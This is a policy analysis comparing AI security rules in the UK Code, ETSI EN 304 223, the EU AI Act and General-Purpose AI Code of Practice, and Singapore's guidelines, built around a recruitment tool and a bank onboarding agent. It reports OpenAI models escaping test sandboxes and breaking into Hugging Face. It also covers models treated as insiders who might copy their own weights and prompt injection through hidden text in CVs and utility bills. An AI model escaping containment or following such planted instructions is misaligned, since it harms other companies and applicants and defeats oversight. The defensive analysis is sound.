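*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compared eleven existing unlearning methods on language models of three sizes. No method could forget the data, preserve the model's other abilities, hide which records had been in the training set and give users verifiable evidence of deletion all at once. These aims can conflict, because an attacker may be able to use the same signal that an auditor uses to verify deletion to learn whose data the model once contained. The paper's proposed method gives auditors internal access to the model and hides the signal from ordinary users. It came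 close to ideal on auditability and leaked little information, but a Data Custodian could use it only if the Developer granted that access.

### Released weights and hosted models

A Developer can do least to dispose of a model when somebody else holds it. Once the Developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them to their own computer. Removing the original download stops new copies from that source, but existing copies still work, and their owners can share or fine-tune them. The Developer could withdraw the licence, which might deter a law-abiding company but would not disable the copies.

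The guide reflects this by telling the open-access team to delete only its datasets, intermediate versions and *unreleased* models when it stops development. Those deletions can still leave users worse off, because if someone later finds poisoned data in the published model, the team may no longer have the material to produce a corrected version. A sensible approach would be to warn users before support ends and keep enough clean material to correct the model for an agreed period. Principle 13 does not require a warning, although the guide's LLM provider notifies customers before it closes a public service.

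A customer of a hosted model can't directly delete everything it may want to, because some of the material is on the provider's computers. For example, an employer that built its own chatbot on an outside model could delete its own prompts, settings, logs and embeddings, revoke its API keys, and ask the provider to delete uploaded files and any version fine-tuned on its data. It could not delete the underlying model, search the provider's backups or remove what the provider's other models had learned from its conversations. Under the guide, Data Custodians should verify that fine-tuning data used through the API has been deleted, but they would probably have to accept the provider's written confirmation.

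The customer has most influence before it signs the contract. The NCSC advises organisations to think about decommissioning at the start of procurement. The UK's Ministry of Justice expects the people responsible for its cloud services to be confident that the provider erases data on request or when they no longer need the service, and sanitises or destroys the storage at the end of its life. An employer could ask for similar commitments, a ban on using its data to train other models, and a deadline for deleting backups. If the provider refused, the employer could still decide not to upload the CVs.

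## From UK code to European standard: ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's committee on securing AI based a standard on the Code, as the UK government (2025) had planned. The committee first turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, published in April 2025 as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). On 8 December 2025, ETSI adopted a lightly edited version with almost the same duties as a European Standard, EN 304 223.

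### What each status means

ETSI's committees normally agree on technical specifications by consensus among their members, and no country is obliged to act on them. A European Standard also needs approval from national standards bodies, which publish standards in each country. ETSI opened the approval procedure for EN 304 223 on 8 September 2025 and closed it three months later. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), feedback came through national bodies in more than 30 European countries.

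Adoption gave those bodies three tasks:

- announce the standard by 31 March 2026
- publish it as a national standard, or formally endorse it, by 30 September 2026
- withdraw any conflicting national standard by the same date.

Some national standards bodies adopted the standard early. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, made its edition valid from 31 December 2025. The Slovenian edition of ETSI's standard (2026) followed on 6 January, after a public enquiry that had closed before the European vote ended. National adoption is mostly administrative. Nkom, Norway's communications authority, follows ETSI's consultations and votes, turns adopted standards into Norwegian ones and translates their titles. It has the right to translate the full text but usually doesn't.

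These tasks bind standards bodies, not companies, so EN 304 223 is still voluntary. In practice, a buyer in Tallinn and a supplier in Oslo can cite the same text in a contract, with no competing national standard that divides the duties differently. The withdrawal rule doesn't cover government codes, so the UK Code can stay in force alongside the standard. The UK government promised to update the Code to match. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* expected the update soon, but in May DSIT's web page for the Code still showed no update since publication.

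ETSI calls the standard "global" in the loose sense that it invites all countries to adopt it. To make adoption easier, ETSI has mapped the requirements to Singapore's guidelines and a NIST profile, but countries outside Europe have no deadline to adopt the standard. European rules also reserve the term "international standard" for standards from ISO, IEC and ITU, as ETSI (2025) acknowledges in a technical report on how its work relates to the EU AI Act.

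### What changed in the wording

The European Standard keeps all 13 principles and all 72 provisions of the UK Code, including every role label and each provision's "shall" or "should". The provision numbers are longer. For example, the UK Code's provision 8.1.2, on cryptographic hashes, is 5.2.4-1.2 in the European Standard.

The most important change is to the definition of a System Operator, which now also covers organisations responsible for a system's "ongoing maintenance". Suppose the employer installs the recruitment tool on its own servers and pays the software firm to keep it up to date. Under the UK Code, the firm could argue that it was only a Developer, whose duty was to supply patches and notify the employer. Under EN 304 223, it is also a System Operator, so it must deliver the patches to End-users as well.

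This partly closes the gap left when a Developer has a patch but an operator fails to install it. However, the tool now has two System Operators, and ETSI does not specify which should keep the logs or test the system before deployment. The employer and the firm would have to settle this in the maintenance contract.

ETSI also connects two of the roles to the EU AI Act. A Developer can be a provider under the Act when it places a system on the market or puts it into service. A System Operator can be a deployer, and can also be a provider if it changes the system. ETSI names no equivalent for Data Custodians, End-users or Affected Entities.

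The statement about changes is broader than the Act, which uses the term "substantial modification" for a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment. If the employer adjusted a scoring threshold that the software firm had designed to be adjustable, it would change the system but probably not enough to become a provider.

The two documents also define an AI system differently. The ETSI standard defines one as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as recommendations, for objectives people have set. The Act adds that the system must infer how to generate its outputs from the input it receives. A CV filter that only applied rules written by a programmer could therefore be an AI system under the standard but probably not under the Act.

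Other changes are smaller. End-users now include all consumers, not just those in the UK. ETSI also dropped the UK government's table of common cases, some of which did not fit the definitions. According to that table, companies that only sell models were likely outside the Code's scope. These companies still have no role in the standard, although ETSI listed vendors among the intended users when it announced the specification.

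EN 304 223 corrects how ETSI's earlier specification, TS 104 223, classified its references. TS 104 223 listed 21 outside documents as normative references, meaning that they were "necessary for the application" of the specification. They included the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, OpenAI's framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and an Nvidia toolkit for restricting chatbots. EN 304 223 has no normative references and lists the same documents as informative references, which organisations may find useful but do not need for conformance.

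### Drafting problems in the standard

Several of the UK Code's mistakes remained after both stages, including the faulty definition of Affected Entities, the inaccurate label for principle 7, the missing label for principle 10 and the instruction to dispose of a transferred model. The definition of End-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", but ETSI does not explain which code this is or include the UK Code in its list of references.

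The standard also contains two unhelpful cross-references that are not in the UK Code. The provision on protecting sensitive data refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause covers the supply chain and does not give them. The provision on checking and cleaning data refers to clause 5.2.2 for rules on open source, but that clause covers infrastructure and does not mention open source, so it would not help a small team that publishes its model.

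The standard is still usable, since a sensible reader can work out most of what ETSI meant. But these errors matter more in a standard than in a government code, because buyers may copy the definitions into contracts and assessors may test products against the exact wording.

### How the phases match the ISO lifecycle

Many organisations already plan their AI work around ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard that defines AI terms and the stages of an AI system's life. A note in EN 304 223 maps the UK Code's five phases to four of these stages.

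| Phase in EN 304 223 | Stage in ISO/IEC 22989 | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design and secure development | Design and development | 1–9 | 57 |
| Secure deployment | Deployment | 10 | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | Operations and monitoring | 11–12 | 8 |
| Secure end of life | Retirement | 13 | 2 |

The mapping puts 57 provisions under a single ISO stage. This could mislead an employer that buys a finished tool and looks only at the stages from deployment onwards. The employer would find the duties to inform End-users and keep logs, but miss the requirements to test the tool before deploying it and to limit its permissions. ETSI warns in its implementation guide, TR 104 128, that some principles also matter in other phases, and gives the testing principle as an example.

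ISO/IEC 22989 also has stages that the note leaves out: inception, verification and validation, continuous validation, and re-evaluation. EN 304 223 has provisions that fit them. For example, the assessment an organisation makes before deciding to create an AI system belongs to inception, and retesting after a major update fits re-evaluation. An organisation that uses the ISO stages would do better to place each provision individually than to rely on the note.

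### Judging conformity

EN 304 223 sets requirements but does not describe what evidence would show that an organisation has met them. For that, ETSI refers readers to TS 104 216, a conformance assessment specification that the standard describes as guidance on how to evaluate AI systems. techUK reported in January 2026 that TS 104 216 was still in development. Without an agreed assessment method, a supplier and its customer could interpret the same provision differently.

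TR 104 128 does not fill this gap. It explicitly excludes advice on verifying conformity, although ETSI intends it to inform test plans and future certification schemes. Like the UK guide, it only suggests measures for the four scenarios.

Provision 5.1.1-1.1, which requires organisations to tailor AI security training to people's roles, shows how far an assessor could get with the guide. For the chatbot, ETSI's suggestions include threat modelling for risk officers and incident response for the chief information security officer. An assessor could turn this into a test:

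1. List the roles that build, run or oversee the chatbot.
2. Obtain the training material for each role and check that it covers the threats those staff have to deal with.
3. Check the records to see who completed the training.
4. Ask a few people about their own work, for example how an engineer would handle a file that might contain hidden instructions.

A company that showed the same general video to everyone would fail at the second step. But the provision sets no minimum for tailoring, so if the company added one slide on secure coding for its engineers, assessors might disagree on whether it passes.

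Provisions that produce a technical result are easier to test. An assessor can check the requirement to release cryptographic hashes as any recipient of the model file would, by comparing the file's hash with the published one. The assessor still needs some judgement, because ETSI does not name an algorithm. A Developer could publish a hash made with MD5, an old method for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash. The assessor could reasonably fail it, since under the provision the hashes should let others verify that a component is authentic.

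The guide also explains when organisations may skip a recommendation, which the UK Code does not. ETSI expects them to follow a "should" unless it is not appropriate, for example because of the type of model they use. The chatbot builder that cannot see its model's internal states would therefore be excused from monitoring them. A company that skipped a recommendation only to save money would have a weaker case.

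In January 2026, ETSI announced a forthcoming report, TR 104 159, that would apply the standard's principles to generative AI. Its planned topics include deepfakes, disinformation and copyright, which go well beyond protecting AI systems from attack.

### Legal standing under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, if a provider follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so it does not have to justify its approach from scratch. The Act reserves this presumption for harmonised standards, so a company does not gain it by following EN 304 223.

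A European Standard becomes harmonised only if it is developed in response to a formal request from the European Commission and the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Approval by national bodies is not enough. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to two other European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 is writing the standards. ETSI stated in its May 2025 report that it was not preparing harmonised standards for the Act. Consistent with this, the EVS catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists "None" under directives or regulations.

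ETSI's publicity could give a different impression, because *A world first* says the new status means "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act". The standard and the Act do overlap. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and ETSI's report links seven of the 13 principles to it. ETSI also notes that principle 2, on secure design, sets out what Developers and System Operators must do in much more detail than the Act does. A provider could therefore use the standard to plan its security work and collect evidence for a regulator.

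But the mapping is too loose to serve as a compliance checklist. For example, ETSI links principle 11, on security updates, only to Article 72, which covers monitoring after a product goes on sale. Article 15 is surely also relevant, since it requires systems to remain secure throughout their lifecycle. ETSI cautions in the same report that conforming to one of its documents does not fully ensure conformity with the related article.

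A working group within JTC 21 is responsible for the security part of the Commission's request, including the standard for Article 15. That standard is meant to help providers of high-risk systems show they comply with the law. EN 304 223 covers AI systems at any level of risk and also assigns duties to operators and Data Custodians. ETSI suggested that its specification could support the voluntary codes of conduct that the Act encourages for systems that are not high-risk.

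The two committees can send experts to each other's meetings, and JTC 21 can cite ETSI's documents in its own. If JTC 21 borrowed provisions from EN 304 223 for a standard, a company that already followed them would have less to do to meet that standard. The presumption of conformity would still come from the JTC 21 standard, and only after the EU had cited it in the Official Journal.

The recruitment tool would need both kinds of document, because the Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. The software firm could use EN 304 223 to divide security tasks with the employer and the data supplier. To show that the tool satisfied Article 15, the firm would need to follow the harmonised standard or make its own case that the security measures were sufficient.

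## European Union: duties placed on the makers of the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable AI models to protect each model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Act does not define "adequate", but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and the duty applies to these companies whether or not they sign. General-purpose models, like the one behind the recruitment tool, can do many kinds of task.

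### Who wrote the EU code and who has signed it

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, which is only for makers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for makers of any general-purpose model. The drafters expected the Safety and Security chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on a website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation.

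By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude's abilities, are also absent from the list of signatories.

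A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission focuses on checking that signatories follow the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This benefit is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, because following the code is not, according to Samwald and colleagues, conclusive evidence of compliance.

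Nearly every measure in the code describes what signatories "will" do, with no distinction between "shall" and "should". Phrases such as "as appropriate" provide the flexibility.

### Which attackers a signatory must resist

Each signatory sets its own Security Goal, a statement of the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also reflect what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The goal therefore has to cover state intelligence agencies only if the company expects them to attack, though the maker of a leading model would find it hard to argue that it does not expect this.

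Two companies could set different goals for similar models, but each has to tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, what its goal is and how its protections meet it. The UK Code also lets organisations decide how much risk to accept, but no regulator checks their decisions.

Samwald and colleagues list the protections in five groups.

| Group | Examples of the measures |
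|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules on portable drives, regular software updates |
| Weights | A register of every device and location that stores them, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
| Access to the weights through software | Approval for each program and person, checked at least every six months; security reviews of the software |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolation of models, checks for tampering with training data |
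| Assurance | Red teaming, rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, intrusion detection and a team to respond |

The measures for weights cover both storage and use. The company encrypts the stored weights and keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip. It decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep them afterwards. While the model is running, the company uses "confidential computing" where appropriate, which means hardware that shields data from other software on the same machine. It also limits how fast data can leave through any software that can access the weights. Weights are very large files, so this limit would slow a thief and give the security team time to react.

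A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. It can also introduce the protections in stages as a model becomes more capable.

#### Insiders, including the model itself

The code treats a model as a possible insider threat. Signatories must guard against a model copying its own weights to another computer or sabotaging training, and the code suggests using a sandbox. Sandboxes can fail, as they did in July 2026. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models did not steal their own weights, but a sandbox has to prevent attacks on other companies as well as weight theft.

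The EU code assigns duties first by type of organisation and then by job within each company. A signatory can meet the commitment to assign responsibility internally by having a board committee oversee the risks and the executives in charge of research or products manage them. Under this arrangement, a different executive, with no role in research or products, monitors the work, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks it.

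#### Outside testing

The code is less strict about outside checks on security than about outside tests of a model's dangerous abilities. Signatories need independent security reviews only if they judge their internal expertise inadequate. For dangerous abilities, they must use independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

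A company could therefore have outsiders test whether its model helps with cyberattacks, while its own staff decide whether the weights are secure against theft. The code requires red teaming "as appropriate", but employees can do it. The reward schemes bring in outsiders, but only to test public-facing parts of the network. If the company commissions an outside security review, it must give the AI Office any available report, subject to confidentiality.

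### When protection may end

A signatory must protect a model until its weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A company that withdraws a model from sale and archives it must therefore keep protecting it, whereas the UK Code leaves open whether archived models need protection. The EU code does not require deletion, but the UK Code instructs organisations to delete data and configuration details when they retire a system.

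The security measures do not include a method of deletion, though the register of devices would show the company where to look for copies. The wording also does not specify who must publish the weights for the duty to end, so read literally, it would end even if a thief posted them online. That would be odd, although little would be left to protect by then.

The security commitment also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. As better open models appear, more closed models become exempt, even if their makers still sell them.

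The exemption does not specify how to compare two models. If one were better at writing code but worse at biology, the company would have to decide whether that made it inferior. The exemption is also based only on what a thief could do with the model's abilities, but a weaker model may still reveal confidential training data. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the Commission could in theory still ask whether the model was adequately protected.

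### Attacks that the security commitment does not cover

The commitment is mainly about theft and unauthorised access. Its only measure against data poisoning is the check for tampering with training data, and it has no measures against model inversion or hidden instructions in a document. A separate safety commitment requires protections that withstand jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules. That requirement applies only as far as necessary to keep systemic risks acceptable, and a rigged shortlist at one employer would not be a systemic risk.

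A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, must report it to the AI Office within five days. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The commitment on incidents does not require the company to tell its customers, whereas the UK Code requires a Developer to warn System Operators about threats it cannot resolve.

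### What the AI Act assigns along the supply chain

#### Information for companies that build on a model

Article 53 of the Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build those models into their own systems. The documentation must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. The code's transparency chapter restates this duty in the signatories' commitment on documentation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

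The Act's list of minimum contents includes the model's permitted uses, the format of its inputs and the origin of its training data. It does not include known security weaknesses, although the software firm could argue that poor resistance to hidden instructions is a limitation. Makers of free, open-source models do not have to provide this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A company that builds on a small open model may therefore have to rely on whatever the maker chose to publish.

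*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for a Chinese business news outlet, describes a channel through which companies like the software firm can complain to the AI Office about a model maker's failings in documentation or cybersecurity.

#### Security of high-risk systems

Article 15 applies to the whole system, not just the model inside it. A high-risk system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its protections must address data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. A CV with hidden instructions would be an input designed to cause mistakes.

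The duty falls on the provider, which in the recruitment example is the software firm. The firm must address poisoning even though it cannot inspect the model maker's training data. Article 25 helps by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The maintainers of a free open-source library such as LiteLLM would normally be exempt from this requirement.

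The employer, as deployer, has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the software firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. The UK Code gives a System Operator more duties, including testing the tool before deployment.

#### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a customer takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system in three cases:

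- It puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Under the second case, the employer can become the provider if it fine-tunes the recruitment tool in a way the software firm did not plan for, even if the tool keeps the firm's name. The 2023 international guidelines left this question open.

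The third case could apply to companies that haven't changed any software. If the employer asks a general office chatbot to rank applicants instead of buying the recruitment tool, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and becomes responsible for security under Article 15. The employer probably has no one on staff who could do that work.

The original provider then loses its duties for that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider and supply information and technical access. It is exempt from this requirement if it clearly specified in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A chatbot company could put that in its terms of use, and it would then not have to help the employer meet its new duties.

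### Which duties apply in December 2026

The duties on model makers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

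The rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, sets out the new deadlines.

| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Model maker | In force and enforceable |
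| Informing companies that build on a model (Article 53) | Model maker | In force and enforceable |
| Securing stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools (Article 15) | System provider | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| Securing high-risk systems embedded in products (Article 15) | System provider | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| Taking over a provider's duties (Article 25) | Customer that changes a system | Delayed with the high-risk rules |

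Even after these dates, enforcement against system providers and deployers will depend largely on national authorities. According to 高, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for supervision by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

#### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the main concern was how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

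Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission could open formal cases that month over the models that escaped from testing, though Faisal wrote that the decision might be delayed until January.

These cases may test whether the Act covers unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this leaves room for doubt about models still in internal testing. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) found that legal experts were also questioning how far the EU's powers extend.

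The code is clearer than the Act, because signatories agree to manage risks during development as well as after release. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so if the Act does not cover a model in testing, a signatory could break its promise to protect that model without risking a fine.

### Whether model makers should have most of the duties

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that general-purpose models underpin many other AI systems. Someone who stole a model's weights could search them for weaknesses that affect every product built on that model. Only the model maker and the companies that host the model for it can protect those weights. One regulator can also question 15 companies closely more easily than it can inspect every employer that uses AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter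 may influence what the world expects of leading developers.

The objection is that attackers often get in where a customer has connected the model to something else. Even if a model maker carried out every security measure in the code, a job applicant could still use a CV to reach personnel files that the employer had let the tool open. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that their chapter covers models and not systems, although they ask signatories to consider the software into which customers may build a model. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told 高 that the companies supplying the technology and the organisations using it should share responsibility, which is hard to assign to a single party.

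The Act does share it, through Article 15 and the duties of deployers, so the objection applies more to the part of the Act now in force than to the Act as written. Until December 2027, neither the software firm nor the employer has a security duty under the Act for the recruitment tool. If a hidden instruction exposed the personnel files before then, the applicants and staff would have to rely on data protection law, which already requires organisations to keep personal data secure.

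## Singapore: duties divided among job roles within one organisation

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) wrote its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) for system owners, the organisations that adopt AI systems, whereas the EU's enforceable security duties fall mainly on model makers. In June 2026 CSA published an addendum on AI agents, which plan and act over several steps. The addendum divides security duties among three groups: Decision Makers, AI Practitioners and Cybersecurity Practitioners.

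In the recruitment example, the employer is a system owner even if it only buys the finished tool. The software firm probably is too, because it adopts the model maker's model. The model maker doesn't adopt anyone else's system, so it fits the description poorly, and the guidelines affect it mainly through what its customers ask for.

The CSA usually uses "system owner" to mean an organisation. But its advice on training lists system owners among an organisation's personnel, alongside developers and senior leaders, so the term can also mean the manager in charge of a particular system. An organisation following the guidelines would benefit from naming that manager, because most of the measures do not specify who should carry them out.

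The guidelines leave detailed controls to a Companion Guide, which the CSA wrote with AI and security practitioners. The Companion Guide refers readers to outside resources such as MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI. Both documents are voluntary. The CSA consulted on drafts of both from 31 July to 15 September 2024 and published the final versions a month later, according to *CSA launches guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2024) by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. In *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), the CSA promises to update both documents as the field develops.

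### Fourteen measures in five stages

The CSA tells system owners to begin with a risk assessment, which has four steps:

1. Identify the security risks to the AI system.
2. Rank them by level of risk, impact and the resources available.
3. Choose controls, for example from the Companion Guide, and put them in place.
4. Decide whether to accept the risks that remain or reduce them further.

System owners should consider repeating the assessment more often than for ordinary software, because an AI system learns its behaviour from data instead of following fixed rules. The owner ranks the risks and chooses the controls, so two employers using the same recruitment tool could protect it very differently while both following the guidelines.

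The guidelines then set out 14 measures. The last column of the table shows who the text names as responsible. Most of the other measures are plain instructions to the reader, such as "Secure the supply chain".

| Stage | Measures | Who is named |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Train staff; assess security risks | Organisations, for understanding the risks |
| Development | Secure the supply chain; weigh security when choosing a model; track and protect assets; secure the development environment | Nobody |
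| Deployment | Secure the infrastructure; plan for incidents; test before release | System owners, for incident plans |
| Operations and maintenance | Monitor inputs; monitor outputs and behaviour; manage the risks of updates; let users report vulnerabilities | System owners, for inputs and updates; operators, for behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models | Nobody |

The supply-chain measure covers training data, models, APIs and software libraries. The CSA warns that a model's weights can carry hidden malware, which an attacker could extract and run on a user's machine. System owners should make sure that suppliers follow security policies and recognised international standards, "or that risks are otherwise appropriately managed". Under that alternative, a small employer that cannot get promises from a large model maker could restrict what the tool has permission to open.

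The CSA also suggests checking components against databases of known vulnerabilities. In the LiteLLM attack, this check would have caught the malicious version only after someone reported it.

When choosing a model, a system owner should consider its complexity, how easy its outputs are to explain and how sensitive its training data is. These factors may make a simpler tool a better choice than a large language model.

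#### Recording inputs and watching behaviour

The CSA says system owners "may wish to" monitor and log inputs to the system, including prompts and queries, because privacy concerns may stop an outside provider from keeping these records. The UK government's guide, by contrast, generally discourages chatbot builders from keeping full prompts. If a job applicant hid instructions in a CV, an employer that followed Singapore's advice would have the text to show investigators, but also a second store of applicants' personal details to protect.

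The next measure is worded more firmly: operators "should" watch for unusual behaviour that could indicate an intrusion or a gradual change in the data. The UK Code is firmer on logging than on monitoring, but an organisation needs both. An employer that noticed a strange shortlist but had kept no inputs would struggle to identify which CV caused it.

The guidelines do not explain how an operator differs from a system owner in this measure. If the software firm runs the tool for the employer, the firm is presumably the operator and the employer is the system owner. The employer could then keep copies of the CVs it submits and the firm could monitor the tool's behaviour, but they would have to agree on this themselves.

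### Disposal without a named person

The only end-of-life measure is that there "should be proper and secure disposal/destruction of data and models", in line with relevant industry standards or regulations. The reason given is that models learn from large amounts of data, some of it confidential, so careless disposal can cause a data breach.

This wording is better than the UK Code's in one respect, because it names models explicitly. It also omits a good deal:

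- It names nobody to carry out the disposal or check it afterwards. The UK Code at least involves Data Custodians.
- It does not identify the relevant standards, so an organisation has to decide for itself how thoroughly to erase a disk.
- It does not mention prompts, logs or assessments, all of which an earlier measure lists as assets to track and protect. A careful employer would treat its logs of CVs as data and delete them too.
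- It makes no distinction between an owner that holds the weights and one that uses a hosted model.

Some teams could miss the measure. Many organisations build AI through MLOps, a process that automates the cycle of designing, developing and operating a model. The CSA's list of stages relevant to MLOps teams runs from planning and design to operations and omits end of life, although these teams may produce dozens of model versions that somebody will eventually have to delete.

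The Companion Guide covers the end-of-life stage more fully. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported in *Singapore* (2024) that the guide has a checklist of controls for each stage, including this one.

### Three groups of staff for AI agents

The CSA explains in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) that agents bring greater risks because they can act independently and have access to tools and data. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may send an email or change a record, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer. This addendum to the 2024 documents is also for system owners. It helps them assess risks based on what an agent can do and offers controls for different stages of the lifecycle.

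A quick reference table lists the controls that concern each of the three groups. At the employer, the head of recruitment might be a Decision Maker, the data scientists who configure the agent would be AI Practitioners, and the IT security team would be Cybersecurity Practitioners. Dividing controls by job role is more useful to an individual employee than the UK Code's company-wide roles.

The table does not list Cybersecurity Practitioners for human approval, the control that requires a person to agree before an agent takes certain steps. This is partly reasonable, because a head of recruitment, for example, knows better than the security team which hiring decisions need a second look. But approval also defends against attack, because it can stop an agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction. Attackers can try to defeat it by flooding reviewers with requests until they approve without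 reading. An employer that followed the table strictly could design its approval process without the security team, the group most likely to anticipate this tactic.

#### Suppliers counted as AI Practitioners

The addendum includes outside suppliers among the AI Practitioners. If the employer builds an agent with its own engineers, a task for AI Practitioners clearly belongs to those engineers. If it buys the agent, the table does not show whether the task belongs to the software firm, the model maker or the one employee who adjusts the settings.

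An employer with no AI specialists would pass nearly everything in that column to suppliers. It would have to turn those tasks into contract terms, and someone would have to divide them between the software firm and the model maker. The UK Code is clearer about this division because it separates Developers from System Operators.

#### No controls for retiring an agent

The addendum's controls stop at operations and maintenance. The 2024 measure on disposing of data and models still applies when an organisation retires an agent. But the agent may also have its own login to the payroll system, stored notes from earlier tasks, scheduled jobs and standing permission to call other software, and deleting the model removes none of these.

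The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that credentials should expire when a job is finished, which would solve part of the problem. The employer would still need to decide which of the three groups keeps the list of an agent's connections and closes them. Cybersecurity Practitioners could revoke the logins, but they may not know about a connection that a data scientist added during a trial.

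### From risk assessment to named staff: a client onboarding agent

The addendum applies its method to cases with different levels of autonomy, including coding assistants, automated client onboarding and automated fraud detection. Onboarding, which means checking new clients and opening their accounts, is a good test of the method because the agent has to read documents from strangers. The example of an invented bank shows how one can start with a risk and identify the person responsible for it.

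The bank starts by mapping the workflow to find where an attacker could interfere. An applicant uploads an identity document and a proof of address. The agent reads both, looks the applicant up in an outside company's database and gives the application a risk score. It then opens the account or refers the case to staff.

Next, the bank marks the data it has no reason to trust and follows it through the map to see which actions it could influence, which is called taint tracing. The uploaded documents are untrusted because anyone could have written them. The model uses their text to produce the score, which can trigger the opening of an account. A criminal might therefore get an account by telling the agent, in white text on a utility bill, that staff have already verified the applicant. The bank also needs to trace the database result, because an intruder at the outside company could alter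 it.

The bank then ranks the risks. A wrongly opened account or a leak of another client's records would do serious harm, whereas staff can easily correct a misread postcode. The bank chooses controls for the serious risks and assigns each control to someone. The assignments below are one possible division. As in the CSA's table, they give Cybersecurity Practitioners no part in human approval.

| Risk | Control | Who could do it at the bank |
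|---|---|---|
| Hidden text persuades the agent to open an account | Input checks look for hidden text; separate software refuses to open an account until the identity check has passed | AI Practitioners build both; Cybersecurity Practitioners attack them in tests |
| The agent reveals another client's records | Limits on agency: the agent can open only the current applicant's file | Decision Makers settle what access the agent needs; AI Practitioners configure it |
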